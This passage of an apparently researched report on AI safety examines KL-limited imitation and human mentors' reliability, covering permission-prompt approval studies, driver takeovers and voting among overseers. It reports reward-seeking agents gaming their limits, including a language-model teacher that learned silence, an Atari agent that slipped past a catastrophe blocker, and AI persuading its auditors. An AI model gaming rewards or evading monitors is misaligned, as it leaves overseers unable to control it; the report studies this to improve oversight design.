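Limiting total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse than limiting KL divergence. The only actions that would become more likely than under the base policy are those that maximize reward, even if the base policy were a perfect copy of the mentor.

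### A teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote the teacher's. The teacher's base policy was also the unmodified Mixtral model. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

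The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty for each unit of divergence. They found it hard to tune, because the agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy or never learned much. They then built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

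With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty messages are short, so many exchanges fit into one conversation. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of it on the same strategy, with moderate success.

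Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it preferred the less optimized of the two policies.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher stays silent throughout even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent diverged more from the people who wrote the training data than from the model that imitated them.

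They also doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, which halved the allowed divergence per token. Empty replies stayed about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. A low average divergence per token therefore offers little reassurance, because a single high-divergence switch can change everything that follows.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily redirect an imitation towards simple behaviour that people rarely show. It does not test the theorem. Silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator, and the only harm was that the teacher was rude. The evidence is also limited to one artificial task and six successful training runs.

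### What the mentor might never do

Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator from the first half of this section as the base policy. While the true model is in the imitator's top set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the mentor does. A policy that stays within a KL budget of the imitator is therefore also within that budget of the mentor. In the two-model example, the imitator gives c zero probability, so a policy with a finite KL budget can never take c.

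The cautious base follows the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do" by excluding any action that, for all the agent knows, the mentor might never take. An ordinary Bayesian base excludes only actions the agent knows the mentor would never take. The cautious base may therefore leave the agent with no permitted action, in which case it should ask for help. The 2021 bound on queries is encouraging, but it covers an agent that only imitates, and Cohen and colleagues prove no separate bound for one that also seeks reward.

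Even if everything works as intended, the agent's only safety guarantee is a limit on its KL divergence from the true mentor. If a noisy mentor takes a fatal action once in 10,000 steps, an agent that has learned this can choose when to take the same action, which uses about 9.2 nats and so fits within a budget of 10. If the mentor took the action once in a billion steps, the agent would need 20.7 nats (own calculation). A pure imitator repeats the mentor's mistakes at the mentor's rate, but an agent that seeks reward can choose the mistakes that increase its reward.

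The budget also lets an agent outperform a suboptimal mentor only slightly. For the mentor who plays the best action 1% of the time, a budget of 20 nats over 1,000 steps lets an agent close to the true mentor raise that share to about 3.6%, and its expected reward from 505 to about 518 out of a possible 1,000. With an ordinary Bayesian imitation as the base, a single switch might let the agent play the best action almost always (own calculation). The same looseness also permits a harmful switch, and KL divergence can't be used to distinguish the two.

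Nobody has tested the proposal, because the cautious imitator is intractable. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate its top set, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. They expect the approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

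In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one reader objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that an agent might extend its idea of normal behaviour to new situations about as well as its idea of reward. A third comment gave a counterexample, in which a person could reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps themselves.

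## How human mentors perform when asked

The preceding calculations used assumed slip rates. Researchers have measured how well people do several jobs that resemble the mentor's, including blocking an agent's mistakes, approving its requests, searching images for rare dangers and taking over from an automated car. In most of these studies, people missed between 10% and 90% of the dangerous cases. A slip rate also depends on how many of the agent's queries are dangerous, so these figures are not themselves slip rates.

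### Blocking mistakes in Atari games

Saunders and colleagues tested a method called Human Intervention RL on Atari games, where errors did no real harm. Two of the researchers acted as overseers and decided what would count as a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting one's own barriers, and in Road Runner losing a life on the first level. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Human oversight and then a trained classifier, or "blocker", prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the agent still died at a rate of 0.0001 deaths per frame, which would mean about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames (own calculation).

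An earlier blocker for Road Runner did much worse. An agent can earn extra points in this game by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats an easy part of the level. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The blocker's training data presumably contained nothing like this, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

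Saunders and colleagues then searched the blocker's 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes and spent 20 minutes correcting them. The retrained blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The overseers had defined the catastrophes themselves and watched a slowed-down game, yet they apparently made enough mistakes to affect the death rate.

The labour also grows as the agent improves. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one in about 100,000 observations, and collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a larger game, Saunders and colleagues estimated that the work would take at least a year. They suggested that the human could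 take breaks until the agent approached unfamiliar territory, but the program that calls the human back would then have to recognize every new kind of catastrophe.

Later researchers have tried several ways to reduce the human's work. One method for training robots uses novelty and risk to decide when a human should step in. Another treats the start of an intervention as a penalty, so the human's correction need not be nearly optimal. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the operator of such a system generally still has to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. The paper's own design gives these tasks to a second learning agent and keeps the human as a backup.

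### Approving an agent's requests

Users of AI agents now do work similar to a mentor's when they respond to a prompt to allow or deny a command. They veto actions instead of choosing them, so their errors are only a rough guide to the errors a mentor would make.

The largest test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's programming agent. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even when approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

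Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make a classifier the default instead of the prompts, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also were not risking their own code. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it submits. Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless.

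Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under the classifier. An action as harmful as deleting rows from a production database counted as serious. Anthropic does not report how many of the harms were irreparable. A model graded the sessions. Anthropic did not randomly assign users to either method, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

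Some users stop answering prompts altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this partly to "approval fatigue", and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

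Non-programmers do better, but still approve many actions they never requested. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who decided on every action allowed these seven 40.3% of the time. Some of these approvals hardly count as errors, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of this group did. But 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which in a real account would have been a small but irreparable loss.

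In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested 80 unpaid volunteers and found that more information helps. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the request doesn't reveal the problem.

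| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

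The benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain. After adjustment, stating it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The study was not preregistered. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers with either of the two fuller interfaces approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. The decisions were part of an exercise, but in real use nobody could take back confidential data once the agent had sent it.

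### Experts and rare dangers

Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were dangerous, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session and caught a much smaller share. The two studies differ in many other ways, but the contrast fits a well-established finding about visual search, that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this "low-prevalence effect" also occurs in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that well under 1% of cases in real cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target.

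Radiologists miss 10% to 20% of cancers, a rate that has barely changed since the early 1990s, according to *Satisfaction of search*. Some of these misses are catastrophic for the patient, but a later scan may catch others in time. Radiologists are also more likely to miss an abnormality after finding another in the same case. A mentor who spots one danger in a situation might overlook a second in the same way.

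Researchers have had mixed results in reducing these misses. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), people missed fewer cancers after being falsely told they had overlooked some, but they also raised more false alarms. When the false feedback covered both kinds of error, misses did not fall. Signing a pledge helped people search for letters but not for cancers in mammograms.

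An extra false alarm from a mentor may be acceptable. If it leads only to an overcautious action, it makes the mentor less optimal but not more dangerous, and most of the safety results tolerate that (own inference). But people do not always miss more targets when targets are rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of experts and novices looking for cancerous blood cells, describes earlier work in which people became more willing to report a target as targets became rarer. The direction of the shift can depend on whether people learn after each case if they were right, so a mentor who rarely gets this feedback may be hard to predict.

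### Taking over a moving car

In the theorems, the mentor's action takes effect in the same step in which the agent asks, but drivers need longer to take over a vehicle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the mean time was 2.72 seconds and the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases that four manufacturers reported, the mean was 1.14 seconds.

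If an agent takes ten actions per second, a driver who needs 2.72 seconds to respond misses the first 27 actions (own calculation). Another policy has to choose those actions, so a theorem that treats them as the mentor's does not describe what happens.

The request may also come too late. In the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars that were about to leave their lanes gave only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds' warning. At 100 km/h, a driver who waited for the 0.56-second warning and then took 2.72 seconds to react would do so about 60 metres after the car had left its lane (own calculation).

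Averages also do not show the drivers who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that some drivers take much longer than the mean, that collisions are outliers, and that takeover time does not measure the quality of the response. *Highly automated driving*, which examined who collides during a takeover, found that success depended mainly on working memory.

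A faster response is not necessarily a better one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a review of 51 studies by Sekadakis and Yannis, found that shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration and more variation in lane position, according to a summary by NRSO, a road safety observatory in Athens. The correlation doesn't show that haste causes rough driving, since an emergency could cause both.

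*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. Wang and Zhou measured safety by time to collision, the time two cars would take to touch if both kept their current speeds. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was closing on the one ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

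These figures don't show that the automation would have done better, because a gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect. A narrower margin also doesn't mean that a crash occurred. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to intervene before the system disengaged, so many of the takeovers were not queries.

A remote worker answering a driverless car's question is closer to a mentor answering a query. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one case. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an unoccupied Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant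 answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

The car had already stopped correctly, and the query led it to do something worse. Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped. There was no crash, so the error was not catastrophic, but it could have been if a child had been in the road. The remote assistant answered a question of fact and did not choose the action, so the exchange was not quite a query in the theorems' sense. One incident gives no error rate, but it shows that a person can get an apparently simple question wrong.

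### Agents ask about selected cases

Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that the company uses remote operators when a car can't work out how to handle a situation, School Bus Fleet reports. The agents in the earlier sections also ask for help selectively. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks when an input is unlike those for which it has stored answers, and the Golden Handcuffs agent asks when its best plan might trigger the penalty. A mentor's error rate can therefore be much higher on these queries than on ordinary cases.

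Suppose a radiologist reads 100,000 scans, of which 500 show cancer, and misses 15% of the cancers. That is 75 misses, or one per 1,333 scans. Now suppose an agent correctly handles 90,000 of the normal scans and asks the radiologist about the other 10,000, including every cancer. If the radiologist is as accurate as before, there are still 75 misses, so asking less often has not reduced the risk. Because the agent has removed only normal scans, the miss rate per query has risen tenfold, to one in 133 (own calculation). Applying the old rate to the 10,000 queries would wrongly predict 7.5 misses.

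The radiologist's accuracy might also change. Cancers now make up 5% of the scans instead of 0.5%, so the low-prevalence effect should weaken. But the scans the agent can't settle may be difficult for people too. The net effect would depend on whether the agent and the radiologist find the same cases hard.

In Yan's study, a model screened the 18 actions for one group of 44 people and sent them only ten for approval, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants answered fewer prompts, and a larger share of the prompts deserved a refusal, yet they approved 46.1% of the seven actions, compared with 40.3% among people who saw all 18 prompts. Better selection did not make these users more careful. However, unwanted actions were common in both groups, whereas catastrophes are rare in most real work.

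Selection affects only some queries. The exploratory spells of the Golden Handcuffs agent and the routine queries of Plaut and colleagues' agent begin at random times. For these, an average rate could be a fair estimate if somebody measured it in the situations the agent reaches, including those the mentor would not have created alone.

### Attention, skill and influence

A mentor may also change over time. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people disengage more often when targets are rare, and so miss more of them. According to Sekadakis's *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, drivers using partial automation monitor the road less and are less ready to intervene. As an agent becomes more competent, its mentor has less to do and may pay less attention.

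Asking less often could make a mentor more or less reliable. Anthropic's testers became worse at spotting danger after dozens of routine prompts, so a mentor who answers only a few queries might stay more alert, but would also get less practice. Suppose a mentor makes a mistake once in 10,000 queries when the agent asks every 10 steps, but once in 1,000 when it asks every 100 steps. The agent then asks 90% fewer queries, but the expected number of mistakes stays at 1 per 100,000 steps (own calculation).

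The amount of skill a mentor would lose is harder to estimate. The approval studies each observed people within single sessions, so they don't measure the effect of months of little practice. Researchers have begun to account for experts who change over time in the theory of when a program should defer, as in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026). Such a change violates Plaut and colleagues' assumption that the mentor follows a fixed policy. Cohen and Hutter's setup lets the mentor's policy depend on the recorded history, so it allows a gradual decline if one of the agent's mentor-models describes that decline (own inference).

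The agent itself may influence the mentor. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* on 18,978 conversations in which AI systems changed people's attitudes more than expert human persuaders did. They warn that a misaligned system could sway the people who audit it. The people persuaded in the study were members of the public, not mentors choosing an action.

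A designer can reduce this risk by limiting what the agent tells the mentor. Hossain and colleagues' interface, for example, takes its facts from a trusted recorder instead of the agent's account. The agent can still influence the mentor through the situations it creates.

### From an error rate to total risk

The following comparison is illustrative, and its figures are this report's own calculations. Reviewers using Hossain and colleagues' best interface approved 24.2% of unsafe requests. If one query in 1,000 gives the mentor an opportunity to cause a catastrophe, and the mentor errs on those queries as often as the reviewers did, the slip rate is 0.001 × 0.242, or about 1 in 4,100 queries.

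Over a million steps with one-dimensional states, Plaut and colleagues' later agent makes about 31,600 routine queries. The exposure formula gives 7.6 expected slips and a 99.95% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the mentor erred as often as Anthropic's testers, who approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, the expected number of slips would be 27.

| | Best interface | Anthropic's testers |
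|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests approved | 24.2% | 86.4% |
| Slip rate if 1 query in 1,000 is dangerous | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 1,160 |
| Expected slips in 31,600 queries | 7.6 | 27 |
| Highest share of dangerous queries that keeps total risk to 1% | 1 in 760,000 | 1 in 2.7 million |

The better reviewers reduce the expected number of slips by a factor of 3.6. Even with them, dangerous queries would have to become 760 times rarer to bring the total risk down to 1%. A designer would find that hard to achieve by improving the interface alone, especially since an agent that asks about unfamiliar situations may make dangerous queries more common.

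A mentor who chooses the action may well do better than these reviewers, since few programmers would think of typing the destructive command that Anthropic's testers approved. But this advantage disappears when the mentor hasn't noticed the danger. Someone who believed that the school bus had no active signals would probably have driven past it too.

A study of the usual size is too small to confirm a sufficiently low slip rate. Keeping the total risk to 1% over 31,600 queries requires a slip rate of about 1 in 3.1 million. If all 1,053 of Anthropic's testers had refused the dangerous command, that would have shown only, with 95% confidence, that such people approve fewer than about 1 in 350 commands of that kind. Demonstrating the required rate directly would take about 9.4 million independent queries with no slips. If a theorem requires a slip rate of exactly zero, no number of trials can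 confirm it.

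## Attempts to relax the mentor assumption

A guarantee that designers could rely on would have to cover mentors who make mistakes. Researchers have studied such mentors, mostly calling them "experts" and mostly in tasks where success is measured by average performance. Their methods can remove much of the harm from random errors, but less of the harm from errors that a mentor makes confidently.

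### Learning what a noisy mentor intends

An imitator that copies its mentor's action probabilities also copies the mentor's accidents. An agent could instead learn the mentor's most frequent action in each situation and always take it. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves how many queries this takes.

In their noise model, the mentor draws each answer from a probability distribution that depends on the input. The agent has a class of models of this distribution, which must include the true one. The margin at an input is the gap between the probabilities of the mentor's most likely and second most likely actions. For the noisy mentor of the first section, who has 100 possible actions and acts at random 1% of the time, the margin is 0.99 (own calculation).

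The agent acts on its best estimate of the mentor's most likely action. It then works out how far any model that still fits the earlier answers could differ from that estimate. If the difference could change which action ranks highest, the agent queries the mentor and updates its estimate.

Suppose the class has N models and the margin is always above ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms of the run length, the agent's regret is at most log N/ε, and it makes at most E log N/ε² queries. E, which is at most N − 1, is the eluder dimension, the greatest number of inputs in a row at which some model that roughly fits the earlier inputs can still be noticeably wrong. If some inputs have a smaller margin, each adds one query to the bound, since even a well-informed agent can't easily tell what the mentor prefers there.

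The agent acts before it asks, so the mentor's answer never takes effect and a mistake in it harms nobody. A wrong guess by the agent does cause harm, and it counts as a single lost point in the theorem.

A designer could reverse the order and let the mentor act whenever the agent asks. In the proof, the agent's choice differs from the mentor's most likely action only in rounds with a query, except with a small probability δ that the designer sets. If the mentor's intended action is always safe, the chance of catastrophe is then at most δ plus the slip rate times the expected number of queries. With 1,000 models, the noisy mentor above and all hidden constants set to 1, the agent makes at most about 7,000 queries. If it makes that many and the slip rate is 1 in 10,000, the mentor has about a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe during those queries, but this risk hardly grows as the run gets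 longer (own inference; Sekhari and colleagues do not propose this version).

This approach handles noise but not misjudgement. If a mentor with two options misreads one kind of situation 40% of the time, the agent learns the right action and always takes it, but at 60% it learns to always take the wrong one. The margin is 0.2 in both cases, so the theorem applies equally to both (own calculation). Even with this approach, a suboptimal mentor limits the agent's performance, because the agent aims only at what the mentor intends.

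Another noise model assumes that people rarely make their worst mistakes. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns inferring an expert's goals from demonstrations, replaces the perfectly rational expert of earlier theory with a "Boltzmann-rational" one, whose probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value. If one action is worse than another by 10 units on the model's scale, the expert chooses it about 22,000 times less often (own calculation). This may describe a careless surgeon who takes more care when more is at stake, but it does not describe a surgeon who hasn't noticed the danger.

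### Practice that starts afresh

Sekhari and colleagues extend their method to tasks in which actions change the state, such as driving. The agent practises in episodes of H steps, and each episode begins from a new state, whatever happened in the one before.

The mentor needs a clear margin only in states that the mentor's intended policy would visit. Sekhari and colleagues point out that a human driver is confident in familiar situations but may not be in an emergency. The theorem therefore doesn't require a driver who never exceeds 80 km/h to brake safely at 130. This weaker requirement is enough because a mistake affects at most the rest of one episode.

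The regret bound is too weak to rule out irreparable harm. With episodes of 100 steps, 1,000 models for each step, a margin of 0.98 and hidden constants set to 1, it allows the agent to lose all the reward of about 720 episodes. If the whole run is a single episode, the bound exceeds the most that the agent could lose (own calculation).

It would be safer for an agent to learn from recordings instead of practising, but this can take far too long. Sekhari and colleagues construct a task in which any method that learns only from recordings of a noisy expert needs on the order of 2^H recordings, where H is the number of steps in the task. For 30 steps, that is about a billion recordings.

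Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the reason clearer in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. Their expert follows a good policy, but at each step, with probability η, its action is drawn from some other distribution, as with the noisy mentor in this report. The number of recordings the learner needs grows like (1 − η)^(−H), where H is the number of steps in the task. With 1% noise and 1,000 steps, only about one recording in 23,000 contains no stray action (own calculation), so the recordings seldom show what the intended policy does late in a task.

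If the noisy expert instead comments on each state that the learner reaches in its own practice, the requirement grows only with the square of H. In one case it doesn't grow with H at all, even if nobody knows how noisy the expert is. The intended policy must be deterministic, and the noise must not be too frequent or too concentrated. If the noise gives no action a probability above ρ, the learner needs about

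log N / (x (1 − η(1 + ρ))²)

episodes to come within x of the intended policy's reward, where N is the number of candidate policies. The expression 1 − η(1 + ρ) is a lower limit on the margin. If all the noise falls on one wrong action, η must be below one half (own inference).

Suppose an episode earns 1 if it avoids catastrophe and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1% noise spread over 100 actions and a target of 1 extra catastrophe in 10,000 episodes, the learner needs about 70,000 practice episodes, again with constants set to 1 (own calculation). A surgical simulator could supply that many, but a hospital could not. Sriraman and colleagues tested their method on modular addition and school mathematics problems, where a wrong answer does no damage. It clearly beat learning from fixed recordings when the teacher was noisy.

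The result in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) also depends on recovery. Querying an expert state by state beats learning from complete demonstrations as long as the expert has a low "recovering cost", meaning that the expert can make up for a wrong action with little added loss. An action that leads into a trap has the highest possible recovering cost. Plaut and colleagues do not require resets, but they do require the mentor to answer consistently.

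### Deciding whether the human is better

A mentor may be worse than the agent in some situations, and an agent that could recognize those situations would do better not to ask the mentor. Research on "learning to defer" trains a program to decide when a human should take over. The first methods treated each decision separately, which can make the program defer too late.

In *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021) take later consequences into account. They start with a fixed machine policy and use records of human decisions from the place where the machine will work to estimate how actions change a patient's condition, and how uncertain those estimates are. At each step, their program compares letting the human act now with waiting one more step, allowing for later handovers in both cases. It defers if the probability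 that letting the human act now is better by more than a set margin exceeds a set threshold.

In an artificial test, the machine lost 5 points in one state and gained 1 in every other state. Its earlier actions made the bad state more likely. A version that considered only the next reward didn't defer until it had reached the bad state, whereas the full method deferred beforehand. The table gives the average value in all four tests.

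| Test | Machine alone | Expert alone | Combined | Steps deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV records, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV records, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

In three of the tests, the combination clearly beat the expert. The difference in the first HIV case was within the margin of error. No clinician took over in any test; in the diabetes simulator, for example, another learned policy took over instead.

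Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, apply the idea to programs that produce a sequence, such as a summary or a delivery route. The program can hand over single items to an expert, or everything from some point onward. The loss assigned to deferring can include the expert's errors, so the program can learn to avoid an expert who performs worse than it does. To do this, the method compares average losses, and it divides each sequence's total loss by the sequence's length. One fatal item in a sequence of 1,000 therefore raises the loss by only a thousandth of the loss assigned to that item (own inference).

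Learning to defer thus works well with a suboptimal mentor and with noise that affects ordinary outcomes, but it needs data from similar situations. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast it with their own agent, which asks for help because it has no learned model of a situation, not because a model predicts that the human will do better. Robots that ask for help based on novelty and risk have a similar weakness to learning to defer. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), their method works only as well as the robot's estimates of novelty and risk.

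### Learning about rare catastrophes

The low slip rates that matter most are the hardest to estimate. If the slip rate is p, the chance of seeing no slip in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np reaches about 3, so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a slip. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives the earlier figure of 30,000 trials. If one slip occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 (own calculation, like the other figures under this heading).

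Joshi and colleagues used HIV data from 32,960 patients. If each patient counted as an independent trial of a treatment and none had suffered a given catastrophe, the data would show only that the catastrophe's rate was below about 1 in 11,000.

Comparing two small rates is harder still. Suppose the human causes a catastrophe in 1 case in 10,000 and the machine in 1 in 20,000. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 470,000 cases handled by each, and would probably include about 70 catastrophes. A program would need that much evidence for every kind of situation in which the comparison might give a different result.

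General-purpose guarantees require even more. Rayan and Tewari bound the loss that the learned rule adds, but one term in their bound shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of examples. If losses lie between 0 and 1, reducing this term to 0.0001 takes about 3 billion examples at 95% confidence.

A Bayesian method such as Joshi and colleagues' can still give an answer when the records contain no catastrophes, but that answer comes largely from the prior. Suppose the records show 10,000 uses of the human's treatment and 100 of the machine's, all harmless. With a uniform prior on each risk, the estimated risks are 1 in 10,002 and 1 in 102. The program would favour the human's treatment only because it has a longer record. This is a sensible precaution, but it is the wrong choice if the human's treatment kills one patient in 20,000 and the machine's kills none.

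### Voting

Several mentors can check one another. Sekhari and colleagues also cover an agent that consults a whole group of experts each time it asks. Its regret is measured against a policy that combines the experts' preferences, for example by majority. The bounds on regret and on the number of rounds with a query are both sums over the experts. With three similar experts, the agent may ask in three times as many rounds, and each of those rounds takes three answers, so the experts may have to give nine times as many answers in total as a single expert would (own calculation). The experts still comment only on states that the agent reaches in repeated episodes.

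A majority vote can overrule the only expert who knows the right answer. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of three drivers, one expert in motorway driving, one in city driving and one in off-road driving. On a mountain track, the two without off-road experience could outvote the third. Sekhari and colleagues therefore also consider a rule, from earlier work by Dekel and colleagues, that counts only experts with a large enough margin. This rule can still count an expert who is consistently wrong, because such an expert also has a large margin.

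For catastrophes, voting works very well if the mentors' slips are independent. With three mentors who each slip once in 1,000 queries, at least two must slip together to form a catastrophic majority. The chance is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 in a million. It is lower still if there are several catastrophic actions and the mentors must pick the same one. (All the remaining figures under this heading are this report's own calculations.)

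If one slip in ten has a cause that makes every mentor slip at once, such as a faulty sensor or misleading display, then 1 query in 10,000 leads to a catastrophic vote no matter how many mentors take part. The table uses the 31,600 routine queries that Plaut and colleagues' later agent makes in a million steps.

| Mentors, each with a slip rate of 1 in 1,000 | Catastrophic votes | Chance of catastrophe in 31,600 queries | Individual slip rate that keeps the chance to 1% |
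|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1 in 3.1 million |
| Three, independent | 1 in 330,000 | 9% | 1 in 3,100 |
| Three, a tenth of slips shared | 1 in 9,800 | 96% | 1 in 310,000 |
| Nine, a tenth of slips shared | 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 1 in 310,000 |

Three independent mentors could each slip 1,000 times as often as a single mentor and still meet the 1% target. If they share a tenth of their slips, each could slip only ten times as often, and adding six more mentors does not restore the lost advantage.

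People can also fail together without any common accident, because a case is hard for everyone. In Anthropic's test, 86.4% of programmers approved the dangerous command. If three such people vote independently on it, the majority approves it 95% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. Under the best interface that Hossain and colleagues tested, reviewers approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, and the same kind of vote would lower that to 14.7%. Either group could have a slip rate below 1 in 1,000 when averaged over mostly harmless queries. The average doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or concentrated in a few cases that most people get wrong.

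The mentors must also agree on which safe action to take. Suppose they always prefer different safe actions and the system breaks ties at random. When one of them mistakenly picks the catastrophic action, the system chooses it one time in three. Any of the three may make this mistake, so the chance of catastrophe is about p, the same as with one mentor.

Guarding against random noise does not require a group of mentors. The noisy mentor from the first section chooses the catastrophic action by accident once in 10,000 times. If the system acts only after the mentor has chosen the same action twice in a row, this accident must happen twice in a row to cause a catastrophe, which occurs about once in 100 million times. Asking twice does not help when the mentor has misjudged the situation, because they will choose the same wrong action again.

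### A safe default

Instead of a majority, a designer could require unanimity and have the agent do something harmless whenever the mentors disagree. This works only if a harmless action exists. Under this rule, three independent reviewers with the best interface would approve 1.4% of unsafe requests, but they would also approve only 63% of legitimate ones, compared with 85.8% for a single reviewer (own calculation).

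Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, do without a mentor. In each round, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a task policy that works well on familiar inputs. Committing earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. They assume that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, so the possible loss grows gradually as inputs become less familiar.

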